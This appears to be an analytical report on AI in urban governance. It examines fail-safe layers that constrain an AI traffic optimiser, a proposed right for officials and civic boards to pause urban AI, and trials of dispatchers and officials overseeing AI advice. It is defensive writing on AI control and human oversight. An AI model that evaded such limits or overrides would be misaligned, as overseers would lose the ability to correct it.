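China does have public debate about AI. *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism* (Fu, 2025) describes critics in the media, universities and policy circles who complain of overhyped technology and uncoordinated deployment, and some see waste in local projects. This kind of debate can influence budgets, but it is much less useful to someone who wants to know why police keep coming to their street.

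In *Generative AI in urban science and practice*, a review in *Nature Cities*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that the value of these models depends less on their novelty than on whether people can evaluate them. Some uses are fairly easy to evaluate. Ni, writing for a Chinese business school, reports that language models on Beijing's public-service question platform handle more than 100 queries an hour with 94% accuracy. A clerk can find the roughly six wrong answers an hour by looking up the rules, but there are no rules against which to check a forecast of next year's crime.

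### The builders' answer

In the UN-Habitat report, Alibaba Cloud founder Jian Wang and his colleagues ask whether a city could develop well on 10% of the resources it now uses. They blame much of the waste on departments that work separately and hoard data. Fieldwork gives this diagnosis some support. When torrential rain hit Zhengzhou in July 2021, the city's high-tech flood controls performed poorly and there were many casualties. Tsai and colleagues attribute part of the failure to poor communication between departments.

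The builders also see some human checks as obstacles. Hangzhou's Qinqing Online platform pays subsidies to businesses with no human approval, and in one week it issued 149,000 payments worth 10.9 billion yuan. Business owners no longer depend on an official who might lose the form or favour a friend, an advantage that critics of automation can easily overlook. Removing human approval works best where a computer can check eligibility against existing records and the city can recover a mistaken payment, neither of which applies to a police stop.

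Wang and colleagues expect future systems to simulate how a new policy would affect traffic, the environment and the economy before a city adopts it. This could make policy easier to contest, provided that opponents can change the assumptions and run the simulation again. Like the critics, they warn that "black-box technologies" could undermine the legitimacy of public decisions, and they want the law to require algorithms that people can explain and audit.

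Elsewhere, however, they write as though cities already had auditable algorithms, and describe these as one of the foundations of public trust in the city brain. Their evidence includes a parking scheme that lets drivers leave first and pay later, in which over 99.5% of users paid on time. That is good evidence that drivers are honest, but payment rates cannot show whether an algorithm treats them fairly.

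A more serious disagreement concerns what counts as work. Wang and colleagues hold that "no data" means "no effective work is being done". This is a reasonable way to find a department that does nothing, but it is unfair to a field worker who walks to a puddle, sees that it isn't a hole and saves the city a repair, unless the platform has a place to record that. Nanchang's experience also suggests that people on the street know things the sensors miss. After lifting its driving restrictions, the city found that adjusting the signals was not enough in complex conditions and added a reporting function to its residents' app.

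In Wuhan, by contrast, Wang and colleagues report that the staff handling planning complaints fell from six people to one after the city's planning institute began using an AI model to help with more than 5,000 public petitions a year. They also report that each case became 30 to 60 seconds faster. But a minute saved on each of 5,000 cases comes to 83 hours a year, or about two weeks of one person's time, which cannot account for five jobs. The institute also reports a timely response rate of 99%, which measures how quickly residents got an answer, not whether it dealt with their complaint. The remaining employee has to get through about 20 petitions each working day and notice if the model has misunderstood one.

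## How traffic signals are made to fail safely

The worst failure of a traffic signal is showing green to two streams of traffic whose paths cross. No operator could catch this in time, so engineers install a separate device in the roadside cabinet to do it. An AI at a higher level of control can make people wait, sometimes for a very long time, but it should have no way to switch on conflicting greens.

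Most of the evidence on how traffic signals are made to fail safely comes from North American standards and agency manuals. These specify how equipment must behave, but they are not proof that the cabinets on a given street comply, and they do not bind a Chinese city. An overseer can still use them as a good list of things to ask for.

### Three layers at one junction

The top layer is the central optimiser, the program that works out how much green time each direction should get. *NTCIP 1202 Version 04* (Joint Committee on the NTCIP, 2025), a draft US standard for messages between traffic computers and signal controllers, calls such a program an "external control local application". It may run on a device near the junction or at a traffic management centre. The Institute of Transportation Engineers (ITE) reports that the committee approved the standard in July 2025.

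The AI optimiser sends requests, and the local controller carries them out within limits it stores itself. These include a minimum green for each direction, the length of the yellow, and a brief red clearance, when the direction that has just stopped and the one about to start both show red. Under the draft standard, a command to end a green early has no effect during the initial green, the walk signal or the time pedestrians need to finish crossing. If the minimum green is seven seconds and the optimiser sends a request to end it after two, the controller waits another five.

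The US national manual on traffic control devices adds rules about the intervals between greens. Under Wisconsin DOT's state edition, *Highway Traffic Signals*, a yellow should last three to six seconds, and its length may not vary from cycle to cycle within one timing plan. The controller also may not shorten the red clearance from cycle to cycle, but may extend it when a detector predicts that a car will run the light. The manual's current edition became the national standard in January 2024, according to the Federal Register (2023).

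The bottom layer is the conflict monitor, which checks the electrical outputs that feed the lamps. Every signalised junction has one, according to the Mid-America Regional Council's (2023) guide for residents of the Kansas City region. If the monitor finds power on two conflicting greens, it overrides the controller and sets the signals flashing. Drivers must treat a flashing red as a stop sign. Wisconsin DOT requires an independent flasher that keeps working when the controller or the monitor is switched off. The manual lets the main road flash yellow while the side roads flash red, but *Flashing Operation*, guidance from the Texas transport department (TxDOT), recommends flashing red in all directions after a malfunction, which seems better when the fault is still unknown.

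An AI's request could produce conflicting greens only if the controller broke its own rules and the monitor missed it. The monitor never uses the AI's output, so a badly trained model cannot affect its result. A request that the controller cannot safely grant should end in a stop. RSMP Nordic, a controller interface specification, describes a "dead lock" in which one set of lights requests green but a conflicting set blocks it for too long. The request then times out, and the controller goes into failure mode.

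This protection has some gaps. ITE's *Requirements Traceability Matrix (RTM)* (2024), a workbook of requirements for the same draft standard, lets a central computer set the minimum green anywhere from 0 to 255 seconds and the yellow from 0 to 25.5 seconds. An AI logged in with an engineer's permissions may be able to change the limits meant to contain it. The city should give it an account that can request greens but cannot write clearance times. The manual also allows clearance times to differ between timing plans, so an AI that chooses among engineer-approved plans is safer than one that writes its own.

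The monitor also cannot detect what drivers see, because it checks only the wiring. Jefferson County's *Knowledge Base* (2021), a Colorado county's help page, warns that crashes and strong winds occasionally twist signal heads until drivers coming from the wrong direction can see them. Drivers on conflicting approaches can then both see a green light even though the junction passes every electrical check.

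None of the layers protects against delay. In the first section's example, the AI gave a side street ten seconds of green without breaking any rule that a controller or monitor enforces. Delay can also endanger people, such as when an ambulance is stuck in the queue or pedestrians tire of waiting and cross on red.

### From a lost connection to a fixed timetable

A controller that loses contact with the central computer can keep operating without it. The Joint Committee on the NTCIP defines a backup mode in which a local schedule or another control link takes over when central commands are absent. ITE's workbook describes a backup timer that restarts whenever a command of a chosen type arrives. The Boston Transportation Department (2024) requires new controllers to support backup and time-based coordination, and to communicate with both the city's existing backup system and its central computer.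 The controllers must also retain their settings without an internal battery.

Time-based coordination works only if the clocks at neighbouring junctions match. RSMP Nordic raises an alarm when a controller loses its time server, and classes this as a minor fault. The effect is minor on the first day, but a clock that drifts by one second a day is half a minute out after a month, which is a third of a 90-second cycle and enough to ruin a green wave.

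Frozen detectors are harder to recognise because they keep sending data. *NTCIP 1202* lets engineers define a detector as faulty if it reports no vehicle for too long, reports one continuously for too long, or counts too many in a given period. *Traffic Signal Equipment*, an agency's purchasing specification, requires similar checks and the automatic disconnection of any detector that fails them. If too little good data remains to choose a plan, the controller in charge of the group switches to time-based coordination.

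These checks catch a detector that is stuck on or off. They may miss a camera feed that repeats its last good minute, since the counts look normal. Comparing neighbouring junctions would help, because most cars that leave one should soon arrive at the next. Tampering with sensor data can also produce normal-looking values, which is another reason to compare independent sources.

The response to a detected fault needs testing too. NTCIP Unleashed (2012), a signal engineer's blog, describes a junction that got a different brand of controller during a system-wide upgrade. When a detector failed, the new controller requested green for only ten seconds, and the green then ended unless cars were passing over a second detector further back. As a result, the light changed while cars were still queued at it. The controller had detected the fault correctly, but someone had chosen the wrong setting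 for its response.

A controller can also receive an implausible plan while its detectors and connection are working. The Joint Committee on the NTCIP wants controllers to check new settings before using them. The central computer opens the controller's database, writes the data and orders a consistency check. The settings become available for use only when the central computer closes the database. A check like this should reject a 90-second cycle whose parts add up to 100 seconds, but it would accept a plan that gives a busy street ten seconds of green, because the controller can run it.

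A city can add its own limits to catch plans that are bad but can still run. For example, it could reject any plan that changes the length of a green light by more than 20% at once or keeps traffic from one direction waiting for more than two minutes. After three rejections in a row, the junction would switch to its fixed timetable. These limits should run outside the optimiser, so that one software fault cannot disable both the optimiser and the limits.

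Returning to fixed timing takes several minutes, because the controller must finish its yellow and red clearance and then get back in step with neighbouring signals. One faulty part can keep it out of step. A post on NTCIP Unleashed describes a pedestrian button that sticks at a junction with a 90-second cycle. The crossing needs 45 seconds from the start of the walk signal to the end of the red clearance, but the timing plan allows only 25 seconds for that direction. The stuck button makes the crossing run in every cycle, so the signal never gets back in step. The engineer had set the central system to send an email whenever this happened.

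### A missing heartbeat in a 90-second cycle

A heartbeat is a regular message showing that the sender is still running. Suppose the AI sends one at the start of every 90-second cycle, together with the green times for that cycle, and the connection breaks after a message that gives the main road 62 seconds of green and the side street 16. The other 12 seconds of the cycle are the four seconds of yellow and two of red clearance that follow each green.

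The city has set the backup timer to 200 seconds. The fixed timetable gives the main road 50 seconds and the side street 28, and would start each cycle 40 seconds later than the AI did.

| Time since the last message | What the controller does |
|---|---|
| 90 seconds | No message arrives. It repeats the last plan. |
| 180 seconds | A second message is missing. It starts the main road's green again. |
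| 200 seconds | The timer runs out. It changes to the fixed timetable, leaves the main road on green and sends an alarm. |
| 240 seconds | It ends the main road's green after 60 seconds: 50 from the timetable and 10 to help it get back in step. |
| 580 seconds | After four cycles of 100 seconds, it is in step with the timetable and returns to 90-second cycles. |

If the AI fails, nobody sees a conflicting green, and the delay is modest. If a green light lets through one car every two seconds, the AI's last plan lets eight cars out of the side street per cycle. If eleven now arrive each cycle, six extra cars are waiting after two cycles, and the fixed timetable, which lets out 14 per cycle, clears them in about four more. With a 15-minute timer, about 30 extra cars would be waiting. A 60-second timer would be too short, because it would run out in every cycle even when the AI was working.

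The same caution applies when the connection returns. If it fails every ten minutes and the AI takes over again at the first message, the junction will spend most of its time resynchronizing. Before returning control to the AI, the city could require an operator's approval and either ten consecutive good messages or 15 minutes of them.

A heartbeat can also continue after the useful part of the program has stopped. Under ITE's workbook, a manager can check that the external program is operating normally by looking up when it last supplied data. A program that sends the same stale plan every 90 seconds would pass this check. It would be better for each message to include the time of the newest traffic count used in the plan, so that the controller can reject a plan based on old data.

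Recovery is slower if the monitor has forced the junction into flash, because in Jefferson County the flashing continues until a technician can fix the fault. For the restart, the City of Toronto (2017) instructs its technicians to set the cabinet switches to hand control and manual flash, reset the monitor, and advance the controller to the main road's amber. When traffic allows, they end the flashing, wait five seconds and move on to red in every direction. They return the controller to automatic, which starts the next green, only when cars and pedestrians have stopped. Restarting the signals remotely would save a journey, but nobody would be there to see whether the junction was clear.

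### Pre-emption and competing requests

Pre-emption puts an emergency vehicle's request above the normal plan, but not above the safety limits. Wisconsin DOT forbids shortening or omitting the yellow, or any red clearance that follows it, on the way into pre-emption, during it or on the way out. (There is one exception on the way in: if the same direction is about to get its green back, the controller may skip the red clearance.)

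Pedestrians have less protection. When the controller switches to pre-emption, it may shorten or omit both the walk signal and the time for people to finish crossing. Suppose a person crosses a 14-metre road at one metre per second, and an ambulance's request arrives four seconds after they step off the kerb. If the controller goes straight to four seconds of yellow and two of red clearance, the ambulance gets its green while the person is still four metres from the far side. Letting the person finish would delay that green by four seconds.

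NCUTCD (2013), the committee that advises on the US manual, recommended letting pre-emption cut pedestrians' crossing time only for trains and for boats at movable bridges. Its council approved the recommendation, but the current manual still allows the cut for any pre-emption. The manual also lets buses get an early or longer green, called priority, but this must never cut into the time people need to finish crossing.

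Early notice removes most of the conflict between giving an ambulance priority and letting pedestrians finish crossing. A platform that knows the ambulance's route, as Hangzhou's did in its staged run, can notify a junction's controller a minute ahead, so the controller can finish the pedestrian phase without delaying the ambulance. This is probably the most useful thing AI adds to pre-emption, and it requires no change to the safety limits.

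When requests conflict, the manual recommends a fixed order based on each vehicle's importance and how hard it is to stop: trains first, then boats, fire engines and ambulances, police cars, light rail and finally buses. A train outranks an ambulance no matter how ill the patient is, and an optimiser should not be able to change that.

The order of priority does not determine which of two ambulances on crossing streets goes first. A city could favour the one that sent its request first or the one that will arrive first. It could also use the dispatch system's estimate of each patient's urgency, but a wrong estimate would delay the patient at every junction as well as in the dispatch queue. Under any rule, the crew that has to wait needs to know. *NTCIP 1202* lets the control centre see whether one request is overriding another, and the manual allows a special light at the junction to show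 that an emergency vehicle has control.

After the ambulance has passed, the controller runs the required yellow and red clearance, serves the direction engineers have chosen for the exit, and returns to its coordinated timing over the next few cycles. The city should set a time limit on the request in case the message that the ambulance has passed never arrives. If the junction has just regained power, the manual advises extra care before the controller responds to any request, because the first lights it shows could send someone into the ambulance's path.

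In a New York University doctoral dissertation, *Facilitating Emergency Vehicle Passage in Congested Urban Areas*, Su (2025) simulated a system that plans an ambulance's route and signal pre-emption together. Each junction has its own learning program, which coordinates with its neighbours. Emergency vehicles' travel times fell by up to 42.6%, and the average for other vehicles fell by 23.5%. Ordinary pre-emption tends to delay other traffic, which Su attributes to a lack of coordination between the junctions around the route. The result suggests that other drivers need not be delayed, but it comes from a simulation, and the 42.6% reduction is a best case. A city would want to see the simulation repeated with a third of the detectors out of service before trusting such a system.

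### Stopping an AI that works as designed

Fallback deals with failed equipment, but it does not help people who wait too long because an AI that is working as intended puts traffic flow first. *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (Mushkani, 2025) proposes that people outside the control room should also be able to stop such a system. The proposal covers electricity cuts and heating in public buildings as well as traffic signals. Mushkani argues that existing laws and standards often call for human oversight, but that none fully specifies who outside the operating organisation may interrupt the AI, on what evidence, and what should run in its place.

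The right to pause the AI has three levels. At the first, a duty engineer can pause it for up to four hours when there is an immediate risk to safety or to the system's integrity. The engineer may act before the evidence is complete, but must log the pause for review. At the second, a designated municipal official can pause it for up to 72 hours when measures of fairness, accessibility or service quality cross agreed limits. At the third, a standing civic board with community members can impose a hold of up to 30 days if the harm is material, persistent or systemic. A hold requires public notice and a plan to fix the problem. Any resident can request a pause, but only the official or the board can grant one at the upper two levels.

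Four monitors supply the evidence. One predicts the rate of hazards per hour, another counts the minutes in a day for which a group loses accessible service, and a third tracks service quality against agreed standards. The fourth is the disparity ratio, which compares the harm to one group with the harm to everyone else:

disparity = (harm to the group ÷ its baseline) ÷ (harm to others ÷ their baseline)

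For a power cut, the harm is the electricity people did not receive and the baseline is the electricity they needed. For a crossing, the measure could be total waiting time divided by the number of people who crossed. If people near a care home wait 72 seconds each and others wait 50, the ratio is 1.44, which would trigger an override because it exceeds Mushkani's illustrative limit of 1.2.

The limit is one hazard per 10,000 hours. If it applies to each junction separately, a city with Hangzhou's 1,300 connected lights could stay just under it and still expect about three hazards a day. A city has to decide what the limit applies to before adopting it.

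At each step, a short algorithm computes the AI's next action and checks every monitor. If all are within their limits, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the algorithm determines the level, logs the evidence, notifies the people concerned, applies the fallback for that level, starts a timer and begins a review.

The algorithm applies the fallback as soon as it determines the level, but the accompanying policy requires a decision by the official or the board at levels two and three. The algorithm also has no step for handing control back. Once the fallback has shortened people's waits, the monitor returns to normal, and a literal implementation would restart the AI that caused the problem.

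### A lemma that needs another assumption

Mushkani proves a lemma about the period when the fallback is running. If the fallback keeps the disparity ratio at or below the limit at every step, the ratio for the whole period also stays at or below the limit. The proof sums the inequality over all the steps and divides by the baselines.

A disparity ratio that stays within its limit at each step can still exceed it over the whole period. Suppose everyone who crosses a road waits 80 seconds in the first hour and 20 seconds in the second, so the ratio is 1 in both hours. Older residents make 80 crossings in the first hour and 20 in the second, while everyone else makes 20 and then 80. Over the two hours, older residents wait 68 seconds on average and the others wait 32, so the ratio is 2.1, far above the limit of 1.2.

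The guarantee holds if the two groups' baselines rise and fall in proportion, or if the harm rate for everyone else stays constant. Without such a condition, the city should calculate the ratio over the whole period as well as at each step.

Even a corrected lemma would have little bearing on traffic lights, because it covers a fallback that enforces the ratio, such as one that shares out power cuts. The proposed traffic fallback is a fixed timetable with a walk signal in every cycle and priority for buses, and it does not enforce a ratio. The ratio can also be low when everyone waits a long time. Mushkani does not claim that the bound applies while the AI is in control.

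### What the simulation found

The traffic simulation covers a grid of 16 junctions with pedestrians and one bus corridor. An adaptive controller runs the lights to maximise traffic flow. The override takes effect when the median pedestrian wait near sensitive sites passes 60 seconds or the buses become too irregular.

With the override available, the median pedestrian wait fell from 90.4 to 55.9 seconds, and the mean fell by 48.2 seconds. Mean vehicle delay rose by 6.0 seconds, from 48.2 to 54.2, about an eighth of the mean reduction for pedestrians. If every vehicle carries one person, total waiting time falls as long as there is at least one pedestrian for every eight vehicles. The average deviation from the planned gap between buses fell from 1.59 to 0.87 minutes.

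All the data are synthetic, and Mushkani presents the results as relative effects, not forecasts for any city. The reported mean pedestrian wait of 54.6 seconds also fits poorly with the design. The fallback limits a pedestrian's red to 60 seconds, so someone who arrives at a random moment should wait at most 30 seconds on average. Perhaps the AI was still in control for much of the simulated time, or the simulation counted waits differently.

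A bigger limitation is that the simulated AI had no constraint to protect pedestrians, while the fallback did. Much of the gain may come from giving a walk signal in every cycle, which a city could require of the AI from the start. The result shows that the fallback inconveniences drivers little, which is relevant to deciding whether to allow overrides, but it does not show that a board would use them well.

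The other two simulations follow the same pattern. In the power-cut simulation, the total cut stayed the same, but the disparity ratio fell from 5.61 to 0.69 because unserved demand among customers without special needs rose from 26.78 to 62.29 megawatt-hours. In the community centre simulation, an override spared older visitors two uncomfortably cold hours and raised the building's energy use by about 1%.

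### The deliberative audit method

Mushkani pairs the override with a "deliberative audit method", which involves residents' organisations before launch. The city first agrees on roles, which services need protection and what the fallback will do. Staff and community groups then use past records and maps to work through scenarios, checking who would wait longer and whether the monitors would detect it. Next, the AI runs in shadow mode, which tests the dashboards and notifications as well as the model. Operators and community groups then rehearse an incident in a tabletop exercise, challenge each other's assumptions and settle the rules for escalation. Finally, the city decides whether to launch and publishes its reasons, limits and fallbacks.

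A worksheet records all this, including the legal basis for each limit and any dissent. After an incident, a second worksheet records which monitor crossed its limit, who stepped in, how long the fallback ran and which groups were affected. It lists technical causes, organisational causes and data faults separately, and it stays open until the repairs are complete. The limits are stored in a configuration file that keeps old versions, so nobody can raise one without leaving a record.

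The method is only partly an audit by this report's definition, because the people who run the system take part throughout and the city approves its own launch. Its strength is that people settle arguments about limits before anyone is angry about a particular junction. City staff and organisations representing older people, disabled people and tenants helped shape the materials and tested the escalation rules in exercises, but they did not supply operating records or endorse the numerical limits.

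### Should a civic board be able to switch off the AI?

The case for a civic hold is that operators and municipal officials may have little reason to act when the AI treats a neighbourhood badly. An operator watches for emergencies, which do not include a 90-second wait outside a care home. The official may have bought the system or, as in Hangzhou, may work under appraisals that reward the use of data. A board has less to lose by admitting the problem. It also does not need to decide in seconds or understand the software, because the harm is slow and the fallback is already tested.

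The board may still act too slowly. An engineer's pause followed by a municipal one lasts 76 hours, a little over three days, and Mushkani sets no rule for renewing either. If the board meets once a month, the AI could be back in control for weeks before the board hears the case. A board that can meet within three days would prevent this, as would a rule that keeps the municipal pause in force until the board meets.

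Political misuse is harder to prevent. A well-organised neighbourhood might seek a hold to keep through traffic off its streets, harming a poorer one that never sends anyone to meetings. Mushkani acknowledges the risk of "strategic overrides" and requires each override to cite a monitor that has crossed its limit. That helps, but somebody still chooses which groups to compare. A city that compares forty neighbourhoods every week may well find one above 1.2 by chance, and a campaigner could use that single result to justify an override.

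A civic hold looks worth trying for routine signal timing, where a mistaken hold would probably delay each driver by only a few seconds. It should cover only the junctions where the monitor crossed its limit. It should also leave pre-emption running, because a board that switches off the AI for the sake of pedestrians has no reason to delay ambulances for 30 days.

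## Experiments on people who supervise AI

Most plans for AI in emergency dispatch rely on the dispatcher to use its good advice and reject the bad, with about a minute to decide during a call. Experiments suggest that people sometimes follow wrong advice, but in the only two randomised trials on real emergency calls, the clearer problem was that they ignored correct advice.

### Cardiac arrest calls in Copenhagen

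When a person's heart stops, chest compressions from a bystander improve the chance of survival. A dispatcher can explain over the phone how to do them, but must first work out from the caller's description that the heart has stopped. In Copenhagen, the dispatchers are nurses and paramedics with six weeks of dispatch training.

Blomberg, Folke and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning as a supportive tool to recognize cardiac arrest*, ran recordings of 108,607 emergency calls from 2014, including 918 cardiac arrests, through a model built by the Danish company Corti. The model recognised 84.1% of the cardiac arrests, compared with 72.5% for the dispatchers. Its median time to recognition was 44 seconds, compared with 54 for the dispatchers. But its precision was 21%, compared with their 33%, which works out to roughly 2,900 false alarms in the year rather than 1,350.

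For oversight, the overlap between the cardiac arrests that the dispatchers and the model recognised matters more than either total. The model caught 117 of the 253 arrests that the dispatchers missed, or 46% (the paper gives 44.5%), while the dispatchers caught only ten that the model missed. Together they could have recognised 85% of all arrests, provided that the dispatchers believed the model each time it was right. The study could not test whether they would, because it used recordings and no dispatcher saw the model's output during a call.

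Blomberg, Collatz Christensen and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*. From September 2018 to December 2019, the same model analysed live calls. Each time it flagged a possible cardiac arrest, a computer randomly selected whether the dispatcher would see an alert. Dispatchers could ignore the alert, but if they followed it, they were instructed to send an ambulance and a physician's vehicle at once. The researchers later checked the calls against the national cardiac arrest registry and compared the confirmed arrests with and without alerts.

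| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Confirmed arrests** | 318 | 336 |
| **Dispatcher recognised the arrest** | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| **Average time to recognition** | 1.71 minutes | 1.70 minutes |
| **Dispatcher gave CPR instructions** | 64.8% | 61.9% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. With samples of this size, the true effect on recognition could be anything from a slight loss to a gain of about seven percentage points. The researchers had planned the trial around a ten-point gain, but the largest possible gain was 9.5 points. They randomised only the calls that the model had flagged, and dispatchers already recognised 90.5% of those arrests without help, compared with 77.5% of all arrests. The trial is good evidence that the alerts did not greatly improve the service, but weaker evidence that they had no effect.

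Dispatchers missed 22 cardiac arrests with an alert on the screen. Blomberg and colleagues blame poor compliance and say they should have taught the dispatchers more about the tool. They also want a model with fewer false alarms. About 82% of the alerts were false, so a dispatcher who doubted one was usually right to, and most of the true alerts were for arrests that dispatchers went on to recognise anyway. If dispatchers in both groups had obeyed every alert, they would have recognised 54 more arrests but sent 1,519 unnecessary full emergency responses, about 28 for each extra arrest.

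Following the alerts may still have been the better policy, since the extra responses would have raised the number of ambulances sent with lights and sirens by only 2.7%, and a missed cardiac arrest is often fatal. But the ambulance service has to weigh that trade-off in advance and explain its decision, because a dispatcher who has just seen four false alerts and has a caller on the line can't easily do so.

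The dispatchers also had little chance to get used to the tool. The whole centre saw about five alerts a day, so one person could easily go several shifts without any. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out that the model gave no reasons for its predictions. The servers were also too small for the load, which left a quarter of the calls during the trial unanalysed.

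### Why a good model may add little

A short formula separates the model's contribution from the dispatcher's. Let *h* be the dispatcher's sensitivity when working alone, *a* the share of the dispatcher's missed cases that the AI catches, and *p* the share of those alerts that the dispatcher heeds. Then

joint sensitivity = *h* + (1 − *h*)*ap*

Suppose *h* is 0.90, *a* is 0.5 and *p* is 0.3. Out of 1,000 real emergencies, the dispatcher recognises 900 without help and misses 100. The AI flags 50 of the missed ones, and the dispatcher heeds 15 of those alerts. Joint sensitivity is 0.915, so the AI adds only 1.5 percentage points even though it flags half of the emergencies the dispatcher misses.

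A better model alone would raise joint sensitivity to at most 0.93, even if it caught every case the dispatcher missed. Keeping the mediocre model and persuading dispatchers to heed 80% of its correct alerts would raise it to 0.94. Speech recognition and language models have improved greatly since the Copenhagen trial, which should raise *a*. These improvements will raise *p* only if dispatchers notice them, most likely because false alarms become rarer.

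The trial gives a rough estimate of *p*. The model had flagged every cardiac arrest in the comparison, so *a* was 1. The increase in recognition from 90.5% to 93.1% therefore implies that dispatchers heeded about 27% of the alerts for arrests they would otherwise have missed. Because the numbers are small, the real figure could be anywhere from zero to about 70%.

The formula also assumes that *h* stays the same when dispatchers start using the AI. If they listen a little less closely because they expect an alert, and *h* falls from 0.90 to 0.88, joint sensitivity drops to 0.898, which is worse than having no AI. Copenhagen's figures show no sign of this. Dispatchers recognised a larger share of arrests during the trial than in 2014, but the two measurements are several years apart. A city can keep checking for this effect by hiding alerts on a small random share of calls, drawn only from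 those where a hidden alert does little harm. That rules out cardiac arrests once the service knows that the alerts work.

### A Swedish trial in which dispatchers mostly complied

Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, tested a risk model at two Swedish dispatch centres, which sometimes have several low-priority patients waiting and only one free ambulance. In half of these situations, chosen at random, the model marked the patient it rated most at risk. The researchers counted a decision as correct if the ambulance went to the patient who later had the worst vital signs on a standard hospital score.

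Across 1,245 situations, dispatchers chose correctly 68.3% of the time with the tool and 62.5% without it. Random choices would have been correct 55.7% of the time, because ties counted as correct. The tool therefore nearly doubled the dispatchers' margin over chance.

The dispatchers followed the tool's suggestion in 80.9% of cases. Had they always followed it, they would have been right 72.2% of the time. Their overrides lowered overall accuracy by about four points. Since they overrode the tool in only a fifth of cases, they were right about 20 points less often than the tool in those cases. This comparison was not part of the trial's original plan, and a score based on vital signs may miss things a nurse has good reason to care about. Still, the result is evidence against treating the power to override as a safeguard in itself.

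The tool also displayed its confidence in each suggestion. High-confidence suggestions were right 78.5% of the time and low-confidence ones 67.4%, but dispatchers followed them about equally often, at 81.7% and 80.3%.

The evidence for a benefit is fragile. Spangler and colleagues stopped their trial before reaching the planned 1,500 situations, and they acknowledge that changing the random seed used to fill in missing data can make the main result statistically insignificant. Dispatchers could see which group a case was in, and some seem to have run the comparison again when they didn't get the tool's advice. Lee, Kim and Chang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, rate this trial at high risk of bias and the Copenhagen trial as raising "some concerns". These were the only two randomised trials among the 18 studies they found from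 January 2021 to August 2026. Newer work, such as Iversen, Ihle-Hansen and colleagues' (2026) evaluation of a stroke detector in *Stroke detection in medical emergency calls*, is again retrospective.

The Swedish dispatchers may have complied so much more because following the tool took no extra effort, though this is a guess. They had to send the ambulance to somebody anyway. To act on the Copenhagen alert, dispatchers had to break off a line of questioning and commit two vehicles, usually unnecessarily.

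### Officials who follow advice they already agree with

Automation bias covers two kinds of mistake. An operator may act on a wrong alert, or miss an incident because no alert appeared. Most experiments on public officials test only the first kind, and the officials show less blind obedience than the term "automation bias" suggests.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, ran three survey experiments in the Netherlands. Participants saw a prediction that conflicted with other evidence, which some believed came from an algorithm and others from a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in any of the three studies, which involved 605 citizens, 904 citizens and 1,345 civil servants, respectively. These results rule out a special deference to machines in that setting, but people may still defer too much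 to both algorithms and experts.

The second study also found that people followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about the person concerned, a pattern Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call selective adherence. The civil servants in the third study did not show this pattern. But they took part shortly after a scandal broke over the Dutch tax authority's reliance on an algorithm that used nationality to help select childcare benefit claims for investigation. The researchers suspect that the scandal had made officials more wary, and nobody knows how long such an effect lasts.

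Police officers behave similarly when the advice concerns their own work. In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen gave 124 Dutch officers descriptions of a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing. A mock AI predicted the offender's escape route, and the officer chose between two places to wait. Officers trusted and followed the AI when its advice matched their professional intuition, but tended to follow their intuition when it didn't.

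Having an officer check the AI's alerts is reassuring if the officer knows something the AI doesn't, but much less so if both have learned the same wrong lesson, for example that trouble comes from one particular estate. The officer will then confirm the AI's alerts, and the high rate of agreement in the records will look like accuracy.

The largest recent experiment used professionals from outside government. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 people in banking and human resources, in Italy and Germany, to choose between pairs of applicants for a loan or a job. Some worked alone, while others had advice from either a "fair" AI, which ignored gender and nationality, or a "generic" one, which favoured men and Germans. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* describes the experiment, and the European Commission's Joint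 Research Centre published the full report in 2025 as *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*.

Participants followed the fair AI and the generic AI equally often, although the researchers had told them that relying on the generic one might lead them to discriminate. Without AI, they slightly favoured women. The fair AI removed that preference, and the generic AI turned it into a preference for men. So the overseers failed to screen out the generic AI's bias.

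Participants picked the applicant the AI preferred only about 55% of the time, even when its grades for the applicants differed clearly, and most would have earned more money by always following it. Gaudeul and colleagues call this tendency to discount a machine's advice algorithm aversion. A person who rejects nearly half of the advice may still fail to identify which advice is biased.

HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment that points more towards people following the AI. Participants chose three of five candidates to interview, first without AI and then with neutral or biased suggestions, and their choices mirrored the bias. Neither hiring experiment closely resembles a control room, but together with the dispatch trials they make it hard to defend a single assumption about how operators will treat an AI, so a city has to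 measure operators' behaviour for each task.

### Watching for hours and then taking over

In all of these experiments, the person was busy. The dispatcher was questioning a caller, and the officer was choosing where to stand. But someone who supervises adaptive traffic signals may watch a screen all evening with nothing to decide.

Psychologists have studied how well people stay attentive during monotonous work since the 1940s, when Norman Mackworth simulated radar duty by having people watch a clock-like pointer for rare double jumps. Participants missed more of the jumps after the first half hour. Automation bias is best documented in jobs with long stretches of routine, such as flying. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc cite an American accident investigation that found it in connection with self-driving cars.

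Nobody seems to have run the equivalent test on the people who watch a city's AI, though it would be easy to set up in a simulator. The city would show the hidden side-street queue described in the first section to one group of operators ten minutes into their shift and to another group after three hours. It would record how many operators noticed the queue, how long they took, and whether their response shortened it.

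After noticing a problem, an operator still has to understand the situation. Someone who takes control of a district at twenty to six needs to know which approaches the AI has been holding back and which ambulances are on their way. An operator who has made no signal decisions for a month will have to work this out while the queues grow. For traffic, this favours the arrangement in the previous section, where a tested fixed timetable takes over first and gives the operator time to think. Dispatch has no such timetable. Its fallback is a dispatcher handling calls without the AI, so staff need regular shifts working that way.

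### Green's case against relying on oversight

Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, draws a harsher conclusion from such evidence. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argues that rules requiring a person to oversee an algorithm can leave the public worse off.

1. Government algorithms can be inaccurate, unfair or too rigid for unusual cases.
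2. Policymakers respond by requiring human oversight of the decisions.
3. People cannot reliably perform that oversight, so the harms remain.
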